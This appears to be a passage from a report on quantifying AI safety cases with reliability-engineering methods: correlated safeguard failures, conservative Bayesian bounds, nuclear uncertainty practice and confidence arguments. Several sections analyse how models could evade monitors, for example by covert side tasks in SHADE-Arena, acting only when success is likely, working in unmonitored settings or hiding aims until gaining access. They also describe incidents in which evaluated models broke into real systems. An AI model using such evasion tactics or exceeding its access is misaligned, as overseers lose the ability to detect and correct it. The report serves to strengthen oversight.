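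Multiplication gives the squared average. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each come up tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time. Neither coin affects the other, but because they are tossed under the same condition, both come up tails 26 percent of the time instead of 25.

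Safeguards can likewise fail under the same conditions. Suppose that each of three safeguards misses 5 percent of easy attacks and 55 percent of hard ones, and that 10 percent of attacks are hard. Each safeguard then misses 10 percent of all attacks. Multiplying the three overall miss rates would give 0.1 percent, but 1.7 percent of attacks get past all three, even if the safeguards are independent on attacks of equal difficulty. If an attacker sends only hard attacks, 17 percent get past all three.

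A fourth safeguard of the same kind would cut the 1.7 percent to 0.9 percent. In the beta-factor example, a fourth safeguard would barely change the 1.1 percent, because the shared cause would defeat it too. A developer who wants credit for an extra safeguard therefore needs evidence about how it performs on the attacks the others miss.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how θ varies, so they tried invented distributions. In one, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10 percent of programs to fail. A majority vote needs 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures are independent. Adding programs can even do harm, because on an input where most programs fail, it makes a wrong majority more likely.

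The theory describes programs picked at random, but designers can aim for a particular pair that does better than independence because its members fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for common failure modes and change the designs to remove them, rather than trusting chance to make the designs different. A developer who runs an input filter and an output monitor on the same language model has added a common failure mode, unless tests show that the two miss different attacks.

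### Testing safeguards together

The most direct check is to run every safeguard on the same attacks and count how many get past all of them. In normal operation, an attack that one safeguard blocks may never reach the next, so the tester has to send each attack to every safeguard separately. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, and 11 attacks get past all three. If the safeguards were independent, the expected number would be one, a joint miss rate of 0.1 percent. The exact 95 percent interval for the joint miss rate is 0.6 to 2.0 percent, which excludes 0.1 percent, so the safety case should use the measured joint rate instead of the product of the three separate rates.

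This check becomes impractical when the safeguards rarely fail. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 10,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same attack one time in 100 million. Confirming that rate would take about 300 million independent attacks with none getting past both. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify taking it as an axiom. An author who can't run enough joint tests to confirm the product of the two miss rates should claim only the joint miss rate that the tests support, even if the product is thousands of times smaller.

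### Attempts that must all escape notice

A model that misbehaves repeatedly gives a monitor several chances to catch it. If each attempt goes undetected with probability e, independently of the others, then all n attempts go undetected with probability e^n.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, contains an argument that needs this kind of multiplication. In the SHADE-Arena test, the model was instructed to complete a side task covertly while appearing to work only on its main task. It succeeded 18 percent of the time with written reasoning that a monitor could read, and 16 percent without written reasoning. Anthropic concludes that a model with similar ability and a genuine hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught".

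For a single attempt, a success rate of 18 percent doesn't justify that wording. Even if the monitor caught every unsuccessful attempt, it would catch only 82 percent of attempts. However, three independent attempts would all succeed only 0.6 percent of the time. Anthropic doesn't mention independence or a number of attempts in that passage, but it is most concerned about hidden goals that a model pursues consistently across many interactions, so repeated attempts are a natural reading.

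The 18 percent is an average over the test, and a model may be much better at some tasks than at others. If it always succeeds at 18 percent of tasks and never at the rest, three attempts at the same task will all succeed 18 percent of the time. The next table uses the beta-binomial model from the check on red-team failure rates to show the cases between this extreme and independence.

| Correlation between attempts | One attempt succeeds | Three all succeed | Ten all succeed |
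|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0.6% | 0.000004% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 7.7% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |

These figures hold only if the model doesn't choose when to try. A model with a real hidden goal might act only in cases where it reliably succeeds. If its success rate in those cases were 90 percent, three attempts would all succeed 73 percent of the time, even though its average success rate over the whole test would still be 18 percent.

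Anthropic tried to study whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to escape testing but often enough for the misbehavior to occur in a larger deployment. It found that the evaluation had not drawn out the model's full ability, and it has no confidence in the result. The February report therefore has no usable measurement of the ability that matters most to whether the word "overwhelmingly" is justified. In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that its evidence was less reassuring about harm from one-off actions than about harm that requires extended evasion. For a one-off action, the relevant figure is the 18 percent, or a higher one if the model chooses when to act.

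The model may also fail at the side task without being caught. If the monitor caught 55 percent of attempts, it would miss 45 percent, and it would miss three independent attempts in a row about 9 percent of the time.

Anthropic acknowledges that the evaluation "does not provide strong evidence" and that the model might do better under other conditions, because it did not fine-tune the model for the task. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* adds that, according to Anthropic, the experiments had methodological problems and the true score was probably lower. METR also expects that more training could raise the score. Three independent attempts would all succeed 0.1 percent of the time if the score were 10 percent, and 2.7 percent of the time if it were 30 percent. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low, but rated itself "Uncertain" on the claim that the model could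 not hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

Anthropic also concedes that monitoring in real use is not always as consistent as it was in the test. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that by summer 2026 roughly half of the tokens (pieces of text) that agents processed reached the monitor. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attempts go unmonitored and that 18 percent of the rest escape notice. Each attempt has a 59 percent chance of escaping notice. If each attempt is independently monitored or missed, three attempts will all escape 21 percent of the time. But if a model always works in the same setting, and half of the settings have no monitor, three attempts will all escape just over 50 percent of the time, and a hundred attempts will all escape 50 percent of the time.

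### From attempts to mitigation

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report extends the argument to four steps. A model that causes harm will probably make several attempts, many of them will probably fall where a monitor can see them, the monitor will probably detect at least one, and Anthropic will then probably mitigate the harm. These probabilities can be multiplied without assuming independence if each is conditional on the earlier steps, as it is in Anthropic's wording. But the conclusion can be improbable even when every step is probable. If each step has a probability of 90 percent, the whole chain holds 66 percent of the time, and if each has 80 percent, it holds 41 percent of the time.

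An average over all misaligned models can also overstate protection against the ones that reach deployment. Suppose that 80 percent of misaligned models are careless and each step holds 97 percent of the time for them, while the rest are careful and each step holds 60 percent of the time. Anthropic would mitigate the harm from 89 percent of the careless models but only 13 percent of the careful ones, which is 73 percent overall. However, earlier tests will have caught many of the careless models before deployment. If half of the remaining misaligned models are careful, the overall figure falls to 51 percent.

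Anthropic restricts this chain to harm it could reverse, and argues separately about irreversible harm. The restriction matters because catching a model on its third attempt does not undo permanent damage from the first.

### One false assumption behind several safeguards

The four hacking exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems all went wrong because of the same false belief, that the test machines could not reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither the company nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, knew the machines were online.

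On paper, there were three safeguards: the machines were supposed to be isolated, the models had had safety training, and Anthropic has filters against cyber misuse. But Anthropic had left the filters off to measure what the models could do, which it describes as safe only if the exercise is properly contained. The prompts also told the models that they had no internet access, which encouraged them to treat real systems as part of the simulation. The belief that the machines were isolated therefore weakened the other two safeguards when isolation failed.

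A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose isolation fails in 1 percent of exercises, a model that reaches a real system attacks it 10 percent of the time, and the filters miss 5 percent of attacks. Multiplying these rates gives one harmful incident in 20,000 exercises. But if the filters are off and a misleading prompt raises the chance of an attack to 50 percent, the rate is one in 200.

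The same belief then affected the search for incidents, because the search depended on knowing which runs had internet access. Anthropic's first review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. This review missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR.

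The later search of 481 million transcripts reduced this dependence by first scanning for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then having Claude review the flagged transcripts. Anthropic already knew of all four incidents before this search found them again, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search as necessary to find them.

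Finding all four known incidents is a modest positive control. It implies with 95 percent confidence that the detection probability is at least 47 percent, if the incidents are independent trials and resemble the undiscovered ones. Using Claude as the reviewer also makes a shared weakness possible. When Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth, its filters against cyber misuse would have blocked all three, and its filters against dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two. In the Mythos 5 incident, the same faulty reasoning about a simulation caused both the model's own restraint and the monitors that read its reasoning to fail.

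The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, but they shared a partner and a false assumption, so they count as roughly one trial when estimating how often isolation fails. The July incident at AISI is separate, because the testers had deliberately left internet access on.

A reviewer can look for shared assumptions in advance by listing what has to be true for each safeguard to work. Any condition that appears more than once is a possible common cause of failure and needs its own test. In these exercises, the isolation, the decision to leave the filters off and the wording of the prompts would all have listed "the machines have no internet access" as a condition. Trying to open an outside web page from each test machine could have shown that this was false.

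## Allowing for doubt about the model: methods from reliability engineering

Checking a likelihood model reduces but never eliminates doubt about it. For example, a tester can measure how strongly prompts resemble each other and still overlook a whole type of attack, and an auditor can plant dozens of flaws without planting the kind that ordinary training produces. Reliability engineers treat the remaining doubt as a source of risk, estimate its size and add it to the total risk.

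### The total-risk calculation

The basic formula separates two cases:

total risk = P(assumptions hold) × risk if they hold + P(assumptions fail) × risk if they fail

Suppose the author of a safety case claims that a system has a one in a million chance of failing dangerously each time someone uses it. A reviewer is 99 percent confident in the assumptions behind that figure. A separate argument provides a fallback bound, showing that the chance is at most one in 100 even if those assumptions are false. The total is then at most

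0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

This is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed risk. The reviewer's 1 percent doubt accounts for 99 percent of it. The table shows how the risk changes when the author improves one part of the case at a time, or has no fallback.

| Claimed risk | Confidence | Fallback bound | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
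| 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | None | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

Making the claimed risk a thousand times smaller has almost no effect on the total risk, while a better fallback cuts it fiftyfold. The fallback must hold even if the main assumptions fail. If the main claim depends on tests that the model may have recognised, a fallback based on similar tests could fail for the same reason. A limit on what the model can access would be better.

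Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make the general argument for this calculation in *Probing the Improbable*. They point out that the probability of catastrophe in a risk report assumes that the report's own argument is sound. In their example, the reported probability is one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million.

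Some evidence supports their figure for flawed arguments. Journals had retracted about six in 100,000 papers in a large database of biomedical research, but one statistical estimate put the rate at between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many errors also never lead to a retraction. To make the chance of a flaw easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15 megatons.

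Another of their cases is a safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. The study put the risk of creating matter that could consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap. The study had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. They repaired the argument and reached an even lower bound, less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, so the formula must include both the chance that the assumptions fail and the risk if they do.

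Doubt about the model could lower a risk estimate of 40 percent as easily as raise it, but it is more likely to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because nearly every alternative is higher.

The risk if the assumptions fail is the hardest number to defend, and Ord and colleagues concede that for colliders nobody has much idea what it should be. In the table, changing only this number moves the total risk from two in a million to one in 100. An author should therefore put as much work into justifying it as into the main argument, and show the total for several values if the evidence doesn't support a single one.

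### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why more testing can't remove the doubt when the required failure rate is very low. One frequently quoted standard, for critical equipment in civil aircraft, is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

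Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000 without one and a 10 percent chance of running for another 9,000. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before the program had an even chance of surviving another billion. An observer who starts with strong confidence needs less testing, but most of the final confidence comes from the starting opinion.

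In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long a tester would wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether fixing bugs could reduce the testing needed. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extend it to predict later failure rates. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli extended the curve to the target of a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and estimated how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be fixed. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. They are so long because testing finds the bugs that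 cause the most frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it lowers the failure rate less. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military control system, where increasing the average time between failures by a factor of 3.7 took nearly 12 times as much testing.

A good record with earlier products doesn't close the gap either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe AI models in a row, the sixth would have an 86 percent chance of being safe, assuming the models are comparable and the developer would have noticed an unsafe one.

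Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit on what anyone can claim, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, though later writers often cite it for one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, and cheaper computing now allows stronger claims. As testing increases, the main constraint becomes doubt about the test equipment and the program that judges each result. The same applies to language models, where prompts are easy to run but independent prompts and reliable graders are harder to get. Littlewood and Strigini add that if they rewrote the paper, the main change would be more emphasis on confidence.

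### The worst case consistent with a stated belief

To combine test results with a starting opinion, an analyst normally has to express the opinion as a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, which few experts can do. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that choosing a convenient distribution adds unjustified assumptions, and that the conclusion depends heavily on them when testing produces few or no failures.

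Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the expert, who gives only a bound and a confidence in it, such as "I am 99 percent sure that the failure rate is below one in 2,000." The analyst then finds the worst curve consistent with that statement and uses it in the calculation.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues derive the result in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The expert believes with probability 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y, where y is the stated bound and x is the expert's doubt.

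1. If the statement is true, the worst possible failure rate is y itself, so the analyst puts the whole probability of 1 − x there.
2. If the statement is false, the worst possible rate is 1, a system that always fails, so the analyst puts the remaining probability of x there.
3. The chance of failure on the next use is the average of the two rates:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With a bound of 0.0005 and a doubt of 0.01, the result is 0.010495, which is 21 times the expert's bound. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt. The two numbers are interchangeable in the formula, so a 1 percent doubt raises the result as much as a 1 percent failure rate would. To justify a failure rate of one in 1,000 this way, an expert would need 99.91 percent confidence in a rate of one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues admit that the result is too conservative to be useful by itself.

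It becomes useful once the system has run without failing. A single success rules out a failure rate of 1. More generally, a system with failure rate z gets through n uses without a failure with probability (1 − z)ⁿ, so high rates quickly become implausible. The worst rate is then a compromise, high enough to do damage but low enough to have stayed hidden, and it lies about 1/n above the expert's bound. After 50 clean uses, the worst-case chance of failure in the example falls from 0.010495 to 0.000573. After more than a few dozen clean uses, a good approximation is

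worst-case chance of failure ≈ y + x / [2.7 × n × (1 − x)]

For the system with a claimed risk of one in a million and 99 percent confidence, the result is about one in 100,000 after 400 clean uses and two in a million after 3,700. By themselves, 400 clean uses would only rule out failure rates above about 0.7 percent. The result depends mostly on the expert's 99 percent confidence, because the clean uses only need to rule out the worst possibilities within the other 1 percent. The result is therefore unjustified if the expert has no good grounds for that confidence.

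A fallback claim helps before any such record exists, by replacing the failure rate of 1 in the second step with a lower one. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the example of a new aircraft with a claimed risk of 10⁻⁹ per flight, 99 percent confidence in that claim and a fallback of 10⁻³. The total risk is about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the claim. They also suggest chains of fallbacks. If the claim of one in a million in the first example fails, there might be a 90 percent chance that a weaker claim of one in 10,000 holds, with one in 100 as the last fallback. The total is then about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴.

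All these calculations require uses that represent the operational profile and a monitor that notices every failure. The worst-case figure can never fall below the expert's original bound, however long the system runs without a failure. To get a lower figure, the expert has to state a further belief at the start. This can be a confidence in a stricter bound, although experts are poor at judging such extreme values, or some chance that the system has no faults. Allowing a chance of no faults may be reasonable for a short program with a mathematical proof of correctness, but few reviewers would accept it for a language model.

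The result is also a probability for the next use, and Bishop and colleagues warn against treating it as a constant rate. In the first example, where the total is one in 10,000, there is a 99 percent probability that the system's failure rate is at most one in a million, and otherwise the rate is at most one in 100. The chance of at least one failure in 10,000 uses is therefore at most about 2 percent. A constant rate of one in 10,000 would make it 63 percent.

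### Autonomous vehicles and new versions

Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A RAND Corporation study calculated that, with driving as the only evidence, a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that it was at least as safe.

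Suppose the engineers aimed for a car 100 times safer than a human driver and, before any road testing, are 90 percent confident that they succeeded. In the worst case, the other 10 percent of the probability lies just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous takes the most miles to rule out. The odds that the car is good enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, which is 95 percent. To get there, a clean record must be only 9/19, or 0.47, times as likely for a car just above the human rate as for one that meets the goal, which takes 69 million miles. If the engineers start with only 10 percent confidence, this likelihood ratio must fall to 1/171, which takes 476 million miles.

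The method can therefore require much less or much more evidence than the standard calculation, depending on a number that the engineers supply. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing that number on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a stop. The method also loses its advantage once there are fatalities. To support a claim that the car is 20 percent better than human drivers after 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles even with the strong starting confidence, compared with about 5 billion in the RAND study.

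The results for new versions matter more for AI developers, who update their models often. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving to support the same claim. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million. This last figure is higher than the old version's because the engineers began with 90 percent confidence that the old version met a very ambitious target, whereas for the new one they have only the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse than its predecessor.

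### Nuclear practice

The nuclear industry learned to separate these kinds of doubt after a public embarrassment. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex system. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial fault and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails.

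A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study in 1978. The group supported the method and wanted the regulator to use it more, but found that the study had greatly understated its error bounds. It couldn't determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

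The Commission's guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, which it revised in 2017, adds a third kind to parameter and model uncertainty and sets out a treatment for each:

- For parameter uncertainty, analysts give each input, such as a pump's failure rate, a distribution. They carry the distributions through the calculation and usually compare the average result with the acceptance limit.
- For model uncertainty, analysts replace an assumption with a plausible alternative and see whether the decision would change.
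- Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the analysis leaves out. For known omissions, analysts can calculate an upper limit or restrict the decision to what the analysis covers. For unknown ones, the plant relies on safety margins and several layers of defence.

Analysts can avoid some of the work on model uncertainty by using a consensus model, one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely adopted by the relevant experts. Analysts at each plant then do not have to justify the same modelling choice again, but an error in the model would affect every plant that uses it.

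A sensitivity study is easy to do for an AI safety case. Suppose the acceptable risk is ten in 100,000 and the main calculation gives four. Allowing for more dependence between prompts raises the result to seven, and allowing for a less reliable grader raises it to eight. Neither change alone would alter the decision. But if the effects multiply, both together give 14 in 100,000, a breach of the limit that analysts would miss if they varied only one assumption at a time.

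Britain had to decide how much confidence was enough when it licensed the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The plan required the software in the main protection system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues report that the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the wider plant then showed that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing after licensing supported that figure with high confidence.

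Relaxing the claim was sensible, because a weaker claim with better support can leave less total risk than a stronger claim that few people believe. But nobody had stated how confident the regulator was in the figure of one in 1,000, or how confident it needed to be. During a later government study, someone proposed a rule that operators should be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", to match the existing British rule on keeping risk low. The authorities had not adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote their paper.

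### The dispute over confidence figures

The formula for total risk needs a number for confidence, and engineers disagree about whether anyone can calculate one for a whole safety case. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods that combine confidence in individual claims into confidence in the conclusion. They changed a few inputs in the methods' own worked examples and got implausible results from every method. Bloomfield and Rushby describe and respond to these counterexamples in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025).

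In one counterexample, a system's safety depends on engineers having found and eliminated every hazard. Given 85 percent confidence that the list of hazards was complete, one method produced 89.5 percent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut the first figure to 0.01 percent, the second fell only to 86.4 percent. An engineer who is almost certain that the list is incomplete should not be 86 percent sure that the system is safe.

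Other counterexamples involve averages. If 19 supporting claims are strong and one is very weak, the average is high, even though the weak claim might be enough to defeat the argument. The average also depends on how the author divides the claims. Two claims at 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent. If the author splits the stronger one into ten claims at 95 percent each, the average rises to 90.9 percent without any new evidence.

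Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should calculate confidence only after they have resolved any objections they can find to the argument and checked that its conclusion follows logically from claims they accept as true. A list of hazards with 0.01 percent confidence would fail these checks. If the list passes, reviewers multiply, so 90 percent confidence that engineers eliminated the listed hazards and 85 percent confidence that the list is complete give 76.5 percent confidence in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example with the split claim contrived, because ten parts of a test campaign would each deserve less confidence than the whole.

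The reply deals with the extreme cases but is less convincing about claims with middling confidence, since a reviewer has to decide whether a claim with 70 percent confidence counts as true. If it does, and 19 other claims have 99 percent confidence, the average is still 97.6 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby use averages only where each claim covers a separate share of the concerns, so a reviewer has to check that the argument has that form.

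A simpler rule is safer when every claim must hold. The doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims, however the claims depend on each other. In the example with 20 claims, the doubts add up to 49 percent, so the rule guarantees only 51 percent confidence. For the four choices in a likelihood model, with 90 percent confidence in each, the rule guarantees 60 percent confidence that all four are right. The actual confidence would be 66 percent if the doubts are independent, and could be as high as 90 percent if they always occur together. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum of doubts for general use, because it makes confidence in the conclusion of a large argument very low. That objection is fair for a case with hundreds of claims, but much weaker for a short list of assumptions that must all be true.

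People who prefer numerical estimates and people who prefer verbal ones can both cite disasters. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently. A reviewer can reduce both dangers by giving a rough number with reasons and checking whether the decision would change if the number were several times worse.

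### What carries over to AI

The total-risk formula applies to AI unchanged. Suppose a developer is 90 percent confident that an AI agent takes a seriously harmful action in at most one task in 10,000, with a fallback of one in 100 if that is wrong. The worst-case chance of a seriously harmful action on the next task is 0.11 percent. After 1,000 monitored tasks with no harmful action detected, it falls to about 0.014 percent if the monitor detects every harmful action, or about 0.018 percent if it detects only half. A gradual release would therefore reduce the doubt substantially before most users had access.

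Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini say that safety-critical industries already deploy systems cautiously, in small numbers at first, although the doubt that motivates this rarely appears in the formal safety claims. They also want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. AI developers could start doing this now. If a developer reviewed 40 of its earlier claims, such as claims that test machines were offline or that a filter was running, and found three to be false, it would struggle to defend 99 percent confidence in the next one.

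Other parts of the engineers' approach transfer less well to AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that an analyst can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but a neural network has no comparable parts. In their framework, assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically an order of magnitude wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Finer estimates would often add little, because doubt about assumptions can easily change a total by a factor of 100.

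AI systems also change while in use, as do their surroundings. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Evidence from one version is weaker evidence about the next, as was the case with self-driving cars. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper is based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that most AI risk models describe one attack against a fixed defence, whereas real attackers and defenders adapt to each other within days.

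Strategic behaviour is a more serious obstacle, because a model, unlike a pump, could choose when to fail. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model is hiding its aims until it gets access it doesn't yet have. Such a model would behave well in every use before then, so a million clean uses would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the doubt would stay at 1 percent. The fallback therefore has to come from something that doesn't depend on the model's motives, such as limits on its abilities or access, rather than from a record of good behaviour. METR used a fallback of this kind when it accepted Anthropic's low risk rating on the grounds that the models' capabilities were limited.

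AI risk modellers also have little history of failures to learn from. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues consider expert judgement a workable substitute, but few experts know both AI and the field under threat. Some researchers have therefore tried using language models as simulated experts. This is partly circular, because the tool used to estimate the risk is the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

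Most current AI risk models also assume that their inputs are independent, and Jackson and colleagues find that developers of these models can rarely justify this. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an analyst thinks an AI model's success rate at each step is equally likely to be 30 or 60 percent. If the rates at the four steps are unrelated, the attack succeeds 4.1 percent of the time on average. If the rates are either all 30 percent or all 60 percent, it succeeds 6.9 percent of the time. Modelling the dependence between every pair of inputs takes a lot of work, because five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45, so Jackson and colleagues see a strong practical case for keeping the number of inputs small.

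They also recommend building several risk models with different structures, as climate scientists do, and comparing the results. If the results differ, the analyst can find out which assumption causes the difference. Even when the totals differ widely, the same safeguard may reduce the risk most in every model, and that may be all a decision-maker needs to know. Similar results are weaker evidence if the models share an assumption or rely on the same benchmark scores or experts. The models may also all leave out the same routes to harm, so Jackson and colleagues warn that many present methods may estimate only a lower limit on the risk. A lower limit can help a developer choose between safeguards, but it can't show that the total risk is acceptable.

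## Writing the assumptions into the safety case

The checks on a likelihood model produce correlations, detection probabilities and fallback bounds, but these help a reviewer only if the author states them next to the claim they qualify. Kaur proposed a form for test statistics, Barrett and colleagues recommended ways to assess and communicate confidence, and the Assurance 2.0 method includes a list of doubts about an argument. None of these covers everything behind a probability claim, but together they supply most of an assumption record, a short form that lets a reader recompute the claim or find a reason to reject it.

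### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a 22-field form that a developer would complete once for each model and type of harm before using a result in a safety case. Ten fields describe the test, including the trial unit, the counts, the number of responses per prompt, the intra-cluster correlation, and the upper bound with and without adjusting for that correlation. Others give the chance that the procedure succeeds against a dangerous model and against a safe one, and the resulting likelihood ratio.

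In one field, the developer states the strongest claim that the test supports, chosen from a ladder of increasingly strong claims. If the harm rate in question is 1 percent, any number of clean prompts supports an upper bound, 138 support a claim that the odds of danger are halved, 458 support a tenfold cut and 915 support a hundredfold cut. A developer with 520 clean prompts can claim the tenfold cut. If the rate in question is one in 10,000, the same result supports only the upper bound of one in 174, and Kaur wants the developer to publish that bound instead of reporting that no harmful outputs appeared.

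The ladder depends on the prompts being independent. If the 520 prompts fall into 52 families whose members pass or fail together, the developer can't even claim to have halved the odds at the 1 percent rate, so an author has to work out how correlated the prompts are before using the ladder.

Kaur also says that a laboratory running the evaluation already has all the data the form needs. This is true of the counts but optimistic for the rest, because the detection probability requires positive controls and another field requires attacks of a kind the developer has held back. The form has no field for the scoring rule, the grader's error rate or the risk that remains if the assumptions are wrong.

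### Confidence for the people who decide

In their 2025 study of a cyber-misuse safety case, Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers assess confidence with a systematic method such as Assurance 2.0, that the field develop standard guidelines for doing so, and that people from outside the company attack the safety case as red-teamers attack a model. They advise against trusting an absolute figure for confidence in a whole argument, but would use such figures to compare versions of an argument or find its weakest part. Practitioners are even warier of numbers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, and 13 took a negative view of quantitative methods, while one took a positive view.

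Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives and regulators a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence and argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence, so that a good rating on one can't hide a bad rating on another. They advise authors to test the diagram on its intended readers, and to write "a 10 percent chance of harm" instead of "a 90 percent chance of no harm", since the positive version can encourage people to take the risk. The evaluator would also sign a "sentencing statement", a list of declarations that includes one that they have identified what evidence could disprove the claim.

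The author of a safety case can choose between a strong claim with weak support and a weaker claim with better support. For example, the author could replace "no unacceptable cyber risk" with a maximum probability that losses will exceed a stated sum. The author then has to argue for that probability using methods that suit the system, whereas a confidence score added afterwards comes from a general formula. An assumption record should accompany a claim of this kind, which includes the probability in its wording.

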